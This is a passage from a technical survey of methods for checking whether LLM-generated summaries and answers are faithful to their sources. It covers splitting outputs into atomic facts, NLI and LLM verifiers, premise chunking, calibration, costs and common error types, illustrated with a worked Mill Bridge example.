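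The extractor in GraphEval is not given the source. This saves money when the source is long, and it prevents the model from copying the right answer from the source while splitting the output. Sansford and colleagues ran Claude 2 at its default temperature of 1, which allows enough random variation that the same text could produce different triples on a second run. A lower temperature is better for a checker whose results have to be repeatable.

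### Copying or rewriting

The extraction prompt in HallDetect, the system of Oukelmoun and colleagues, instructs the model to copy claims verbatim from the output so that it doesn't silently correct them. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives an example of such a correction, starting from a text that contains a false statement about Lanny Flaherty. If the extractor changes it to the correct statement that Flaherty was born on December 18, 1949, the verifier will approve a fact that the text never contained.

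However, verbatim copying also copies pronouns. A claim such as "He scored twice" cannot be checked without the sentence that names the player. Oukelmoun and colleagues call this the main bottleneck in their system, because pronouns separated from a distant name lead to false reports of contradiction.

Pronouns in the source can also lower entailment scores. *FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the extracted fact names Chris Gunter but the source passage has "he". The NLI model gave the pair an entailment score of 0.09. Replacing the pronoun in the source with the name raised the score to 0.83.

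FIZZ therefore replaces pronouns in both texts before it splits the summary. This raised average balanced accuracy from 64.8 to 69.2 per cent in a test on two sets of news summaries, one of CNN and Daily Mail articles and the other of BBC articles. All of the gain came from the first set. The model that resolves the pronouns has 11 billion parameters, which makes FIZZ slow.

### Making a fact understandable on its own

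Replacing pronouns is one part of *decontextualisation*, which means rewriting a fact so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. Phrases such as "the fire", "the following year" and "more examples" also need rewriting, because they depend on something mentioned elsewhere.

According to Liu and colleagues, earlier systems concentrated on different parts of the task:

| System | When it adds context | What it concentrates on |
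|---|---|---|
| SAFE | After splitting | Pronouns and phrases such as "the company" |
| Molecular Facts, DnDScore | After splitting | Which person or thing a name refers to, with as little added text as possible |
| VeriScore | While splitting | Modifiers of time and place |
| TriQua | While splitting | Many kinds of context, as qualifiers |

Claimify, from 2025, first selects the relevant content, then resolves any ambiguity in it, and only then extracts the claims, according to Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*.

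Molecular Facts and DnDScore have a good reason to keep additions short, because additions can introduce errors. "The repairs cost £3 million" needs only the name of the bridge to be clear. "The repairs to Mill Bridge that the council approved after residents complained cost £3 million" is also clear, but if the amount is wrong and no residents complained, the fact would still fail after someone corrected the amount.

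The extractor can only add context that is in its input. VeriScore gives the model the three sentences before the one it is splitting and the one after it. In TriQua's tests, the model worked on pieces of about 300 characters and also received the previous piece. In both systems, a name that appears only at the start of a long answer may be missing from the input when the model splits a later passage.

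For a faithfulness check, the context should come from the output or the user's question, not the source. Suppose an output about two bridges gives the cost of repairing one but names the wrong bridge. An extractor that looked up the amount in the source could put the right bridge's name in the extracted fact, removing the error before the check. TriQua's prompt forbids a similar mistake, expanding a name or abbreviation when the text does not give the full form.

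### Filtering out invented facts

Language models sometimes add facts from their own knowledge while splitting a text. When Yang and colleagues had a model split a sentence about a mass that had risen some 50 feet above sea level, one of the resulting "facts" was "The mass is a noun", which no news article would support. FIZZ rates a summary by its lowest-scoring fact, so a single such addition can make a faithful summary fail.

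FIZZ filters the facts by running the NLI model on the summary itself. Each summary sentence serves as the premise and each extracted fact as the hypothesis. If e, c and n are the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutral for sentence j and fact k, FIZZ keeps the fact when

e(j,k) > c(j,k) and e(j,k) > n(j,k) for at least one sentence j

It drops every other fact before looking at the source.

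In the Mill Bridge example, "The repairs to Mill Bridge cost £3 million" should pass this filter even though the source contradicts it, because the filter only tests whether the output contains the fact. A silently corrected version with £2 million should fail because it contradicts the output. The filter can catch facts that the extractor invented or corrected, provided that the NLI model gets these easier comparisons right, but it cannot restore facts that the extractor left out. It may also drop a correctly extracted fact that combines information from two sentences, since it tests one sentence at a time.

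A fact can also pass the filter and still cause a false alarm. FIZZ extracted "The tweet was about a rocket landing" from a sentence that the source supported. The full sentence received a high entailment score, but the best score for the extracted fact was only 0.33. FIZZ could have rejected a faithful summary because of this one fact.

### Measuring the quality of extraction

A good set of facts has three properties. The original text *entails* each fact, so the extractor has invented nothing. The facts together *cover* the original text. Each fact is *self-contained*, so a verifier can judge it without the surrounding sentences.

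Liu and colleagues measured the first and third for TriQua, RefChecker and VeriScore. They used 157 ChatGPT biographies and 200 GPT-4 answers from LongFact, a collection of questions on subjects such as psychology and virology. The same model, Qwen3.5-397B, extracted the facts for all three systems and then served as one of two judges. These are its verdicts:

| System | Facts from LongFact | Entailed, biographies (%) | Entailed, LongFact (%) | Self-contained, biographies (%) | Self-contained, LongFact (%) |
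|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 5,198 | 99.5 | 92.9 | 98.4 | 91.3 |
| VeriScore | 10,686 | 99.6 | 97.0 | 99.2 | 98.0 |
| TriQua | 10,032 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.8 | 95.4 |

The formats perform about the same on biographies, because most sentences in a biography connect a person with a date, a place or a job, which suits any of them. On LongFact's more abstract subjects, plain triples do clearly worse. The second judge, GLM-5, was stricter but ranked the systems in the same order for entailment on LongFact, with scores of 90.6, 95.7 and 98.1 per cent.

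VeriScore extracted the most self-contained facts, but Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes added context that was not in the original text, which is consistent with its lower entailment rate.

Even the best of these rates leaves a fair number of errors in long texts. TriQua extracted about 50 facts from each LongFact answer, and 1.5 per cent of them were not entailed, or about three for every four answers. RefChecker produced nearly two such facts per answer. A checker that rejects a whole text because of one flagged fact would need a filter like FIZZ's to work with either extractor.

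None of these percentages measures coverage. RefChecker extracted only about half as many facts from LongFact as the other two systems. It may have packed more into each triple or left more out, and an entailment rate does not show which.

Huang's *DecMetrics* does score coverage. It has three measures, each of which uses an NLI model:

- *Completeness* is the probability that all the facts, joined together, support the original text. Here the facts are the premise.
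- *Correctness* is the share of facts that the original text supports. Here the original text is the premise.
- *Semantic entropy* measures how little the facts repeat each other. The method puts two facts in the same cluster if either one entails the other. If P(C) is the share of facts in cluster C, the score is −Σ P(C) log P(C).

The first two of the four Mill Bridge facts would probably form one cluster, because "The council approved the repairs in May" implies that the council approved repairs. The three clusters would then hold 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the facts, and the entropy would be 1.04 with natural logarithms. Four facts with no overlap would have an entropy of 1.39. An extractor that returned the output unchanged would have high completeness and correctness but an entropy of zero.

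Entropy is of little use without the completeness and correctness scores. In Huang's tests, the small model Llama-3.2-3B had by far the highest entropy, 2.62, but its completeness was 24 per cent and its correctness 11 per cent. It produced many different statements, most of them unsupported by the text.

Huang also used the three measures as rewards to train small extractors. The largest, with 780 million parameters, reached 99.0 per cent correctness and 93.7 per cent completeness. Qwen3-32B, which is about forty times larger, reached 94.8 per cent and 95.7 per cent. The comparison favours the smaller model because it was trained and tested on the same measures. The NLI model that produces the scores is also specialised. It was right on 99.1 per cent of Huang's test pairs but on only 72.0 per cent of pairs from MultiNLI, where an ordinary NLI model reached 94.0 per cent.

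### Failures and their symptoms

Users of a checker will mostly notice these failures through odd results in later steps. The table illustrates each failure using the Mill Bridge output.

| Failure | What the extractor returns | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Lost modifier | A fact about the approval, but nothing about May | A wrong month would pass; in other texts, a correct figure without its date conflicts with another figure in the source |
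| Severed pronoun | "It approved them in May" | A neutral or contradiction label on something that the source supports |
| Invented fact | "Mill Bridge crosses a river" | A flagged fact that nobody can find in the output |
| Silent correction | "The repairs cost £2 million" | Every fact about the cost passes, but the output still has the wrong amount |
| Omitted content | No fact about the residents | The invented complaint passes, and part of the output has no matching fact |
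| Over-splitting | "A council exists", "May is a month" | A long list of trivial or repeated facts |
| Lost connection | Separate facts about the complaints and the vote, without "after" | Every fact passes, although the order of events may be wrong |

TriQua's prompt has the model skip opinions, predictions and advice, because nobody can check them against the world. A faithfulness check should include them. If a summary calls the bridge repairs "long overdue" and the source contains no such judgement, the summary has added something, so a prompt borrowed from a factuality system needs to be changed to extract these statements too.

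**Over-splitting** is easiest to see in the number of facts. When Magomere and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model split individual biography sentences using FActScore's prompt, it produced an average of 10.8 facts per sentence, compared with 2.4 from their own trained extractor.

Three of the researchers then rated facts from four extraction methods without knowing which method had produced them. FActScore's facts covered the text well but scored close to zero for uniqueness because they overlapped heavily. Some were trivial, such as "12 February 2025 is a date". The rating guidelines include a similar example, in which "James was born in 1998" is split into "James was born" and "1998 exists". Checking these two facts would not reveal a wrong year of birth. Each extra fact also requires another run of the verifier and adds another chance of a false alarm.

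Splitting too little also makes detection worse. DyDecomp, an earlier system that learns when to split, averaged 1.7 facts per input in the same experiments. On a set of long chatbot answers, it identified only 8 per cent of the unsupported answers. Yang and colleagues found that wordy facts also reduce accuracy. They tried five language models as extractors for FIZZ with the same prompt, and average balanced accuracy ranged from 65.2 to 71.0 per cent. The best model, Orca-2, wrote the shortest facts. The models differ in other ways too, so length may not fully explain the result.

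### Supported facts with a false connection

A lost connection is the hardest of these failures to notice, because nothing in the list of facts looks wrong. In an example from *Mind the Link* (Lee, Jung and Choi, 2025), the drug company Pfizer announces trial results on a Monday, and the US regulator, the FDA, grants emergency authorisation three days later. A summary of this source puts the authorisation before the announcement. A typical extractor splits the summary into one fact about the authorisation and another about the announcement. The source supports both facts, so the summary passes.

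FRANK, a collection of summaries with errors labelled by type, includes errors of this kind. Lee and colleagues found that FIZZ missed 45.5 per cent of them, while FENICE, another 2024 checker that splits summaries into atomic facts, missed 90.9 per cent. The difference is probably partly because FIZZ uses the lowest score and FENICE uses the average.

To catch more of these errors, Lee and colleagues add facts that keep the connection:

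1. A parser converts the summary into an Abstract Meaning Representation graph, as in FactGraph.
2. A program looks for links of time, cause or purpose between two events.
3. For each link, it keeps the two events and their participants, and a second model turns this part of the graph back into a sentence.
4. Another model replaces the pronouns. The system then drops any sentence that the summary does not entail or that nearly duplicates an existing fact, and adds the rest to the checker's list.

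With the extra facts, FIZZ missed 38.6 per cent of the connection errors and FENICE 79.5 per cent. All four percentages fit a total of 44 errors, so FIZZ may have caught only three more and FENICE five more. FENICE also became worse at detecting wrong details of time, place or manner, missing 60.3 per cent of them, up from 55.1. Lee and colleagues attribute this to averaging, because extra facts with middling scores can lift a summary's score over the threshold when it is already close.

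The new facts can introduce errors. One FRANK summary describes a shooter who *tried* to ram the gates before firing at a guard. The added fact, "The shooter rammed the gates before firing at the guard," keeps the order of events but turns the attempt into a success, and it passed the filter.

A prompt can deal with the same problem more simply. In Magomere and colleagues' method, the model first lists the relations in a sentence, including cause, time, comparison, attribution and negation, then writes facts that must preserve them. VeriScore's longer claims and TriQua's qualifiers for cause and sequence can also keep a connection intact. Lee and colleagues warn that splitting may also lose information such as expressions of uncertainty, the source of a statement, and conditions.

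### Trained extractors

Training a smaller model to extract facts is an alternative to prompting a large one. Magomere and colleagues trained their extractor, DAD, from the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained it on 13,700 examples written by a 405-billion-parameter model. In a second stage, they rewarded it for correct formatting, for facts that led the verifier to the right verdict, and for meeting a checklist of quality criteria. In the blind ratings, DAD's facts scored higher than those of the 405-billion-parameter model on most criteria.

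The checklist was important. Without it and the examples, the model learned during training to split less, going from 2.0 facts per sentence to 1.5. This worked well on text like the training data, but on a different dataset the results were worse than with no training.

*Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (Popovič and Färber, 2025) introduces JEDI, an encoder, which is a model that labels text instead of generating it. In a single run, JEDI finds words that are likely to start a fact, pairs them with possible end points, and classifies each resulting span as entailing the hypothesis, contradicting it or neutral. Every fact is a stretch of the original text, so none can be made up by the model.

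However, JEDI splits the premise, which in a faithfulness check is the source. Splitting the output instead would require a different arrangement and new training data. JEDI's spans also keep their pronouns. In the paper's example, a passage about the newspaper *Ottawa Sun*, one span is "It is published by Sun Media", and a verifier given only that span could not identify the newspaper.

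## Scoring each fact against the source

After a model splits the output into facts, a verifier compares each fact with the source. The result depends on which model is used as the verifier and how much of the source it receives at a time.

### Long premises and short ones

As the early metrics showed, NLI classifiers trained on short premises are less reliable when the premise is a whole article. The sentence that refutes a fact is a small part of the article, and the rest, which is about the same subject, can make the fact look supported. Oukelmoun and colleagues, who built HallDetect, call this the "dilution effect". Classifiers also have a maximum input length. HallDetect cuts off any text beyond it, so the classifier may never receive the end of a long article.

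More recent verifiers also do worse on long sources. Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial ones on LLM-AggreFact. Balanced accuracy was 80 to 81 per cent on sources under 200 words and 74 to 75 per cent on sources of 800 words or more. The long sources come from a different mix of datasets, which may account for part of the drop.

Checking a fact against single sentences avoids the problem of length but, as with *SummaC*, can miss support that is spread over several sentences. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer claiming that verified new users of a subscription service can get one seven-day extension of the free trial. The support for this claim is spread over three sentences in the source. One restricts the extension to the free trial, another restricts eligibility to new users with a verified identity, and a third gives the length as seven days.

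### Widening the premise step by step

FIZZ, the system of Yang and colleagues, starts with single sentences and adds context only for facts that need it:

1. The NLI model compares the fact with each source sentence, and the program keeps the highest entailment probability.
2. If entailment is also the most probable label for that sentence, the program stops there.
3. Otherwise it forms five windows of two or three consecutive sentences, all of which include the best sentence, and runs the model on each.
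4. The fact's score is the highest entailment probability from any of these comparisons.

Suppose the bridge story began with "The council met on 3 May. Councillors approved repairs to Mill Bridge." Only a window containing both sentences should entail F2 ("The council approved the repairs in May"). If the date appeared at the top of a long article and the vote at the end, no window would contain both.

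On summaries by the best summarisation systems of the time, the wider windows raised balanced accuracy from 68.0 to 73.2 per cent for CNN and Daily Mail articles, but only from 69.4 to 69.7 per cent for BBC articles.

FENICE, which Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli (2024), in *FENICE*, introduced at about the same time, also begins with sentences. It scores a fact f against a premise p by

S(p, f) = P(entailment) − P(contradiction)

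and picks the source sentence with the highest score. It then replaces names and descriptions in that sentence with other expressions for the same person or thing. One fact in the paper is about the rugby player Billy Vunipola, while the best sentence refers to "the 24-years-old player". The pair scored only 0.6 because nothing in the sentence links the two. With the name in place, the sentence is a much better premise.

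If the score is still below 0.8, FENICE also scores the fact against every passage of five consecutive sentences and against the whole document, and uses the highest score. This step raised average balanced accuracy from 61.5 to 71.6 per cent, a larger gain than any other part of the system produced. Scirè and colleagues also tested FENICE on stories averaging 664 sentences. Many facts matched a paragraph better than any single sentence, presumably because summaries of fiction condense so much.

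Both systems widen the premise only when the score is low, so they never recheck a fact that one sentence seems to support. If a later sentence in the bridge story reported that the mayor had vetoed the repairs the next day, a summary's claim that the work was going ahead might still pass because the earlier sentence supports it.

### Choosing premises by similarity

Another way to shorten the premise is to keep only the parts of the source most similar to the fact. *Graphing the Truth* (Agrawal, 2025) does this in GraphEval+, an extension of GraphEval. A language model extracts triples from both the source and the output. For each output triple, the program finds the source triples closest in meaning and gives the NLI model only those as the premise.

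GraphEval+ reached a balanced accuracy of 53 per cent on 1,600 news summaries, barely above chance. The original GraphEval, which uses the whole source as the premise, scored 71.5 per cent on the same summaries. Agrawal suggests that the low score was partly due to a rule that counted any failure to extract triples as a hallucination. Splitting the source can also cause new errors, because a supported fact has no evidence left if the extractor misses the relevant source triple.

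A simpler version used sentences instead of triples and resolved pronouns. It scored 67 per cent with sentences on their own and 70 per cent with one neighbouring sentence on each side. It took about 30 minutes, while GraphEval+ took about eight hours.

### HallDetect: five chunk sizes and two maxima

HallDetect uses premises of several sizes for every fact, whatever the first result:

1. The program divides the source into m roughly equal groups of sentences, for m = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. This gives at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 chunks.
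2. The NLI model compares the fact with every chunk.
3. The program finds the highest entailment probability over all the chunks and, separately, the highest contradiction probability.
4. It subtracts the second from the first.

In symbols, for a fact f and chunks k,

Score(f) = max over k of P(entailment | k, f) − max over k of P(contradiction | k, f)

The score runs from −1 to 1. The two maxima may come from different chunks, so a fact gets a high score only if some part of the source supports it and no part seems to contradict it.

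To apply this to Mill Bridge, suppose the news item has four sentences:

> (1) On 3 May the council approved repairs to Mill Bridge costing £2 million. (2) Work will begin in September. (3) Drivers will have to use the ring road. (4) The bridge dates from 1887.

There are only seven different chunks, because groups can't be smaller than a sentence. F3 is "The repairs to Mill Bridge cost £3 million" and F4 is "Residents had complained." The probabilities here are invented:

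| Chunk | F3: entailment | F3: contradiction | F4: entailment | F4: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences 1–4 | **0.10** | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Sentences 1–2 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Sentences 3–4 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Sentence 1 | 0.02 | **0.95** | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | **0.05** | **0.06** |
| Sentence 4 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

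Score(F3) = 0.10 − 0.95 = −0.85

Score(F4) = 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01

The source clearly contradicts F3. The contradiction probability is only 0.62 against the whole text but 0.95 against the first sentence alone, so the smaller chunk shows the error more clearly. For F4, the neutral label gets nearly all the probability in every chunk, so the maximum entailment and contradiction probabilities are both small and their difference is close to zero.

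FENICE subtracts first and then takes the maximum, rather than taking the maxima separately. With the figures in the table, that gives −0.01 for both F3 and F4, because the third sentence has nothing to do with the cost and its difference of −0.01 is the highest in the column. Such a rule can flag both facts, but it often cannot show which one the source contradicts.

A HallDetect score near zero is ambiguous too. If one passage supports a fact with a probability of 0.90 and another contradicts it with 0.90, the score is zero, the same as for a fact absent from the source. Such a conflict could arise if the council had approved two rounds of repairs at different prices. Saving both maxima and the chunks they came from requires no extra scoring and lets users tell the two cases apart.

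The independent maximum also makes false alarms more likely, since a spurious contradiction in one chunk can give a well-supported fact a low score. On long sources, even the smallest chunks can be large enough to bring back the dilution that the method is meant to prevent. For example, a report with 160 sentences has chunks of at least ten sentences.

### Checking parts first, then the whole

RT4CHART handles the same trade-off with a prompted language model. It splits the source into overlapping chunks, by default 25 sentences long with 10 shared between neighbours, and the model labels the fact as entailed, contradicted or absent for each chunk. The overall label is "contradicted" if any chunk contradicts the fact, "entailed" if at least one chunk supports it and none contradicts it, and "absent" otherwise.

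The model then checks every fact again with the whole source in the prompt. The prompt also points to the relevant chunk if the first label was "entailed" or "contradicted", but gives no hint if it was "absent". In either case, the model has to find the evidence afresh. This second check lets the system combine the three sentences about the free-trial extension, and it could also catch the mayor's veto.

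In Yu and colleagues' tests, the second check made the system stricter, though one might expect it mainly to clear supported facts and so reduce false alarms. On 408 answers and summaries, recall rose from 65.5 to 71.8 per cent and precision fell slightly, from 85.1 to 84.5 per cent. On a larger set of 2,675, recall rose from 88.1 to 92.0 per cent, precision fell from 81.1 to 78.1 per cent, and F1 stayed the same.

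Chunk size affected false alarms more. On the larger set, precision was 63.6 per cent with chunks of 15 sentences and an overlap of 10, 77.2 per cent with 25 sentences, and 77.1 per cent with 35. Recall was close to 90 per cent in each case. Small chunks probably remove context that would resolve an apparent contradiction, and because a contradiction in any chunk overrides the other results, one such mistake is enough to mislabel the fact.

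### General NLI classifiers

The scoring method that takes the least compute is an ordinary NLI classifier. HallDetect and FENICE both use a version of DeBERTa-v3-large trained on several NLI collections. It has 435 million parameters, needs less than 1 GB of memory and returns separate probabilities for contradiction and neutral.

Splitting a sentence into facts does not necessarily make it easier for such a model to classify, even though short facts should suit it. In *Atomic-SNLI*, Huang (2026) tested four classifiers on Bowman and colleagues' photo captions, first with whole hypotheses and then with hypotheses split into facts. In the second test, a hypothesis counted as a contradiction if any of its facts was contradicted, and as entailed only if every fact was supported. Splitting lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. The models found more of the real contradictions but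 also reported too many.

The difference is small partly because 89 per cent of the hypotheses contained only one fact. The separate facts had no human labels, so the test cannot show how much of the loss came from the classifiers and how much from the strict rule for combining their verdicts.

Huang then trained models on 625,000 pairs of a caption and an atomic fact. The smallest DeBERTa model's accuracy rose from 84.2 to 85.9 per cent on hypotheses with two facts and from 76.5 to 86.6 per cent on those with three. With four facts it fell from 88 to 72 per cent, but there were only 25 such hypotheses, so the model made just four more mistakes. Training on short facts looks worthwhile, although results on captions are weak evidence of performance on long sources.

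### Classifiers trained to check documents

Other classifiers were trained on document-claim pairs, which are much closer to the task. Most return a single score for how well the document supports the claim.

HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard, is one of these. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the company has used it since 2023. They also developed a second approach because existing detectors have limits. Yu and colleagues tested HHEM on whole answers from their smaller test set. Every answer it flagged contained an error, but it found only 27 per cent of the answers with errors. They did not test it on separate facts, where its recall might be better.

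TrueTeacher is much larger, with 11 billion parameters, but its balanced accuracy still varied widely in Scirè and colleagues' tests, from 52.8 to 81.9 per cent across six groups of news summaries.

MiniCheck (2024) showed that a small model could match GPT-4 at this task after training on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims. According to Si and colleagues, its 7-billion-parameter version learned from 35,000 examples that a much larger model generated. That version ranked first on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard when *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* announced it.

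A single score cannot separate F3 from F4 because both should score low. If the repair step needs to distinguish them, a three-label NLI model can then classify only the flagged facts, which are usually few.

### Verifiers that explain their verdicts

FaithLens, Si and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter verifier, writes out its reasoning, then a short explanation for the user, and finally a label. Its training had two stages:

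1. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote reasoning and explanations for claims that already had labels. The researchers dropped examples where it had reached the wrong label, where the explanation did not make the right label more probable, or where the example did not help with a varied set of other cases. This cut the data from 52,000 examples to 28,000.
2. The model then practised on further claims and received a reward for the right label, for correct formatting, and for an explanation that led an untrained 8-billion-parameter model to the right label.

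FaithLens had an average F1 of 86.4 per cent on twelve datasets, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for MiniCheck. The datasets were a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact plus one other, so these scores are not comparable with those on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. Without the reward for explanations, F1 was 85.7, so rewarding explanations did not reduce F1.

The reward measures whether an explanation helps a weaker model. An explanation that cites the wrong sentence could still earn the reward by pointing to the right label, so a reviewer should check the evidence as well as the label.

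Training a small model to reason can make up for its size. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters to write a short rationale before each verdict. It scored 78.1 per cent on LLM-AggreFact, slightly above MiniCheck's 77.4, but only 57.5 without the reasoning step. Prompting the untrained model to reason step by step made it less accurate, so the gain depended on training.

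Rao and colleagues took their training examples from LLM-AggreFact, which probably raised their model's score on that benchmark. On SciFact, a separate collection of scientific claims, their model scored 64.7 per cent and MiniCheck scored 50.0 per cent, no better than guessing. Neither is a safe choice for scientific text without further testing.

### Prompted language models and the probability of "Yes"

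A general language model needs no special training for the task. In ACUEval, which Wan, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *ACUEVAL*, describe, the prompt contains the source and one fact, and the model answers whether they are consistent with "Yes" or "No". The score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to those two words:

score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20, the score is 0.75. Unlike the bare answer, the score distinguishes a narrow decision from a clear one.

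A score of 0.75 means a 75 per cent chance that the source supports the fact only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 75 of every 100 facts with this score are supported. The formula does not guarantee this. The probabilities describe which word the model is likely to produce next, and they can change with the wording of the prompt. Dividing by the sum also hides how much probability went to other words. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "No" has 0.01, the score is still 0.75, although the model was almost certain to begin its answer with another word.

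NLI classifiers have a similar problem. Bowman and colleagues' examples are split equally among the three labels, whereas most facts in a modern summary are supported. Anyone who needs real probabilities has to label a few hundred facts from their own material, group them by score and count how many in each group are supported. A yes-or-no verdict only requires choosing a threshold on one part of the labelled data and testing it on the rest, as Wan and colleagues did.

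Some methods adjust the scores without labelled data. *Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents HaluMap, which refines its NLI predictions using relations within each text. This may improve the verdicts, but it does not replace comparing the scores with actual error rates.

Wan and colleagues also found that accuracy can depend heavily on the set-up. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles written by language models, balanced accuracy was 89.5 per cent when each call checked one fact and 73.7 per cent when one call checked them all. Checking all the facts in one call did not reduce accuracy on summaries from older systems. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter one lowered accuracy on the language models' summaries to 48.6 per cent. Rao and colleagues' results show that today's small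 models are far better, but a prompt that checks all the facts at once still needs testing before anyone relies on it.

Scoring facts separately also reduced a bias toward summaries written by GPT-3.5. When the same 70-billion-parameter model scored whole summaries, it rated GPT-3.5's above human-written ones, even where human judges had preferred the human-written summary. The fact-by-fact scores mostly agreed with the judges' preferences.

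Changing the model can change how strict the check is. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, recall on their larger test set rose from 92.0 to 99.2 per cent and precision fell from 78.1 to 66.3 per cent. A threshold or review budget set for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

### The strongest small verifiers in late 2026

*Decision models* now lead the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. Given a question with a fixed set of options, they return a probability for each option without generating text. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) stress that decision models assign these probabilities directly to the options, rather than deriving them from the words a model might write. The probabilities still have to be tested for calibration.

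Five of the scores below come from the leaderboard as Hobbs and Hinson recorded it in mid-November 2026. The scores for ThinknCheck and MiniCheck come from Rao and colleagues.

| Verifier | Parameters | Balanced accuracy (%) | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5 | Probability |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0 | Probability |
| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | 78.7 | Probability |
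| Jev 1.13.0 | Not published | 78.7 | Probability |
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | 78.1 | Rationale and verdict |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8 | Probability |
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4 | Score |

The differences in average score are too small to decide the choice. Hobbs and Hinson's own system had a 95 per cent confidence interval about two points wide, the same as the distance between the first and last rows. Nimble-v4 scores less than two points below nimble-v4-max and is a third of the size, so it is a sensible first choice where memory is short. For long documents, the separate results are a better guide than the averages, which hide large differences. On full-length news articles, all the decision models in the table scored below 68 per cent.

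### What a check costs

The price of a check depends on the number of facts, the number of calls for each fact, and the amount of text and the size of the model in each call. For a source of 40 sentences, the methods described above work out as follows:

| Method | Calls per fact | Source sentences read per fact | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIZZ | 40, plus 5 for a weak fact | 40 to 53 | Small NLI classifier |
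| FENICE | 40, plus 37 for a weak fact | 40 to 260 | Small NLI classifier |
| HallDetect | 29 | 200 | Small NLI classifier |
| RT4CHART | 3 | 90 | Language model |
| ACUEval | 1 | 40 | Language model |

These figures exclude extraction and pronoun replacement, which can be slow. HallDetect reads the whole source five times for each fact, once per chunk size. If the source is shorter than 16 sentences, some of the chunks are identical, and skipping the duplicates saves those calls. HallDetect also extracts at most ten facts from an output, which limits computation but leaves everything after the tenth fact in a long answer unchecked.

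Many calls to a small classifier may still need less computation than one call to a large language model. However, Oukelmoun and colleagues did not measure running times, and they concede that one long call could be competitive if the language model can reuse its processing of the source. Such reuse requires the source to come before the fact in the prompt, so that every call starts with the same text.

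Si and colleagues report the cost of checking about 1,200 claims with each model. GPT-5.2 cost $15.30, GPT-4o $7.30 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning $1.20, while FaithLens cost about $0.10 on a rented processor. At those rates, checking a summary with ten facts costs about 13 cents with GPT-5.2 and less than a tenth of a cent with FaithLens. The difference hardly matters for one legal brief but is significant for a service that produces a million answers a day.

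A *cascade* sends every fact to a cheap verifier and passes only the doubtful ones to an expensive model. Hobbs and Hinson report that when do Rosario and Atef tested one on 495 claims, it changed the cost more than the accuracy, and that the two models were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. The saving can be modest. In Hobbs and Hinson's own system, two fast models together settled only 20 per cent of claims, getting 98.7 per cent of those right, and the rest went to a larger model.

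### Typical errors

**Numbers** that don't match the source are a good reason to check a fact again, but not enough reason to reject it outright. Hobbs and Hinson's system has a rule that compares the digits in a fact with those in the source. In the benchmark, it caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. Supported claims are about three and a half times as common there, so the rule rejected both kinds at about the same rate. A strict comparison can fail when a number has been rounded, when a total has been added up from figures in the source, or when "£2m" is written as "£2,000,000".

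**Negation and opposition** can mislead a classifier that responds to the wrong part of a passage. Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate their method with a story in which a mayor praises a new transit plan and a council member votes against it. The false claim "Mayor Ortiz opposed the expansion" gets an entailment probability of 0.18 from the sentence about the council member. The story doesn't mention underground parking at the new stations, but a claim that they will have it gets a contradiction probability of 0.21 from a sentence saying the plan does *not* change the bus routes, and its score is −0.15 instead of zero. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a slightly negative score is weak evidence of contradiction. A simple way to test a verifier is to add "not" to facts it has accepted and see whether the verdicts change.

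Inference over several sentences fails when the premise is too narrow, as with the free-trial extension. It can also fail when all the evidence is present, if the verifier requires the source to use the same words as the claim. Hobbs and Hinson examined a sample of their system's errors on claims from Wikipedia and found that most of the system's own mistakes came from strictness, such as rejecting a fair paraphrase or a claim because of a trivial missing detail.

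Plausible additions are the most dangerous errors for a reader because they seem to belong in the text. The two commercial verifiers that Hobbs and Hinson tested accepted about 89 per cent of supported claims but caught only about 66 per cent of unsupported ones. On news articles, one of them caught 21 of 57 unsupported claims. A verifier might miss an addition such as "Residents had complained", since complaints often come before repairs. A language model used as a verifier may also accept a true addition because its training data supports it, even though the source does not.

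A good precaution is to have the verifier quote the sentence that supports each fact and to treat a fact without a quotation as unsupported. RT4CHART's judge must return evidence for every fact it labels as entailed or contradicted. The quotations also need checking, because even when RT4CHART correctly found a contradiction, the passages it quoted matched those chosen by human annotators with an F1 of only 54.8 per cent. A program can at least confirm that the quoted words occur in the source, which rules out invented evidence.

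## Turning fact scores into a verdict on the whole text

The verifier scores each fact, but an editor has to decide whether to publish the whole text, and a researcher may want one number for comparing two systems. *Aggregation* combines the fact scores into one result for the text, and the same scores can pass or fail a text depending on the rule used to combine them.

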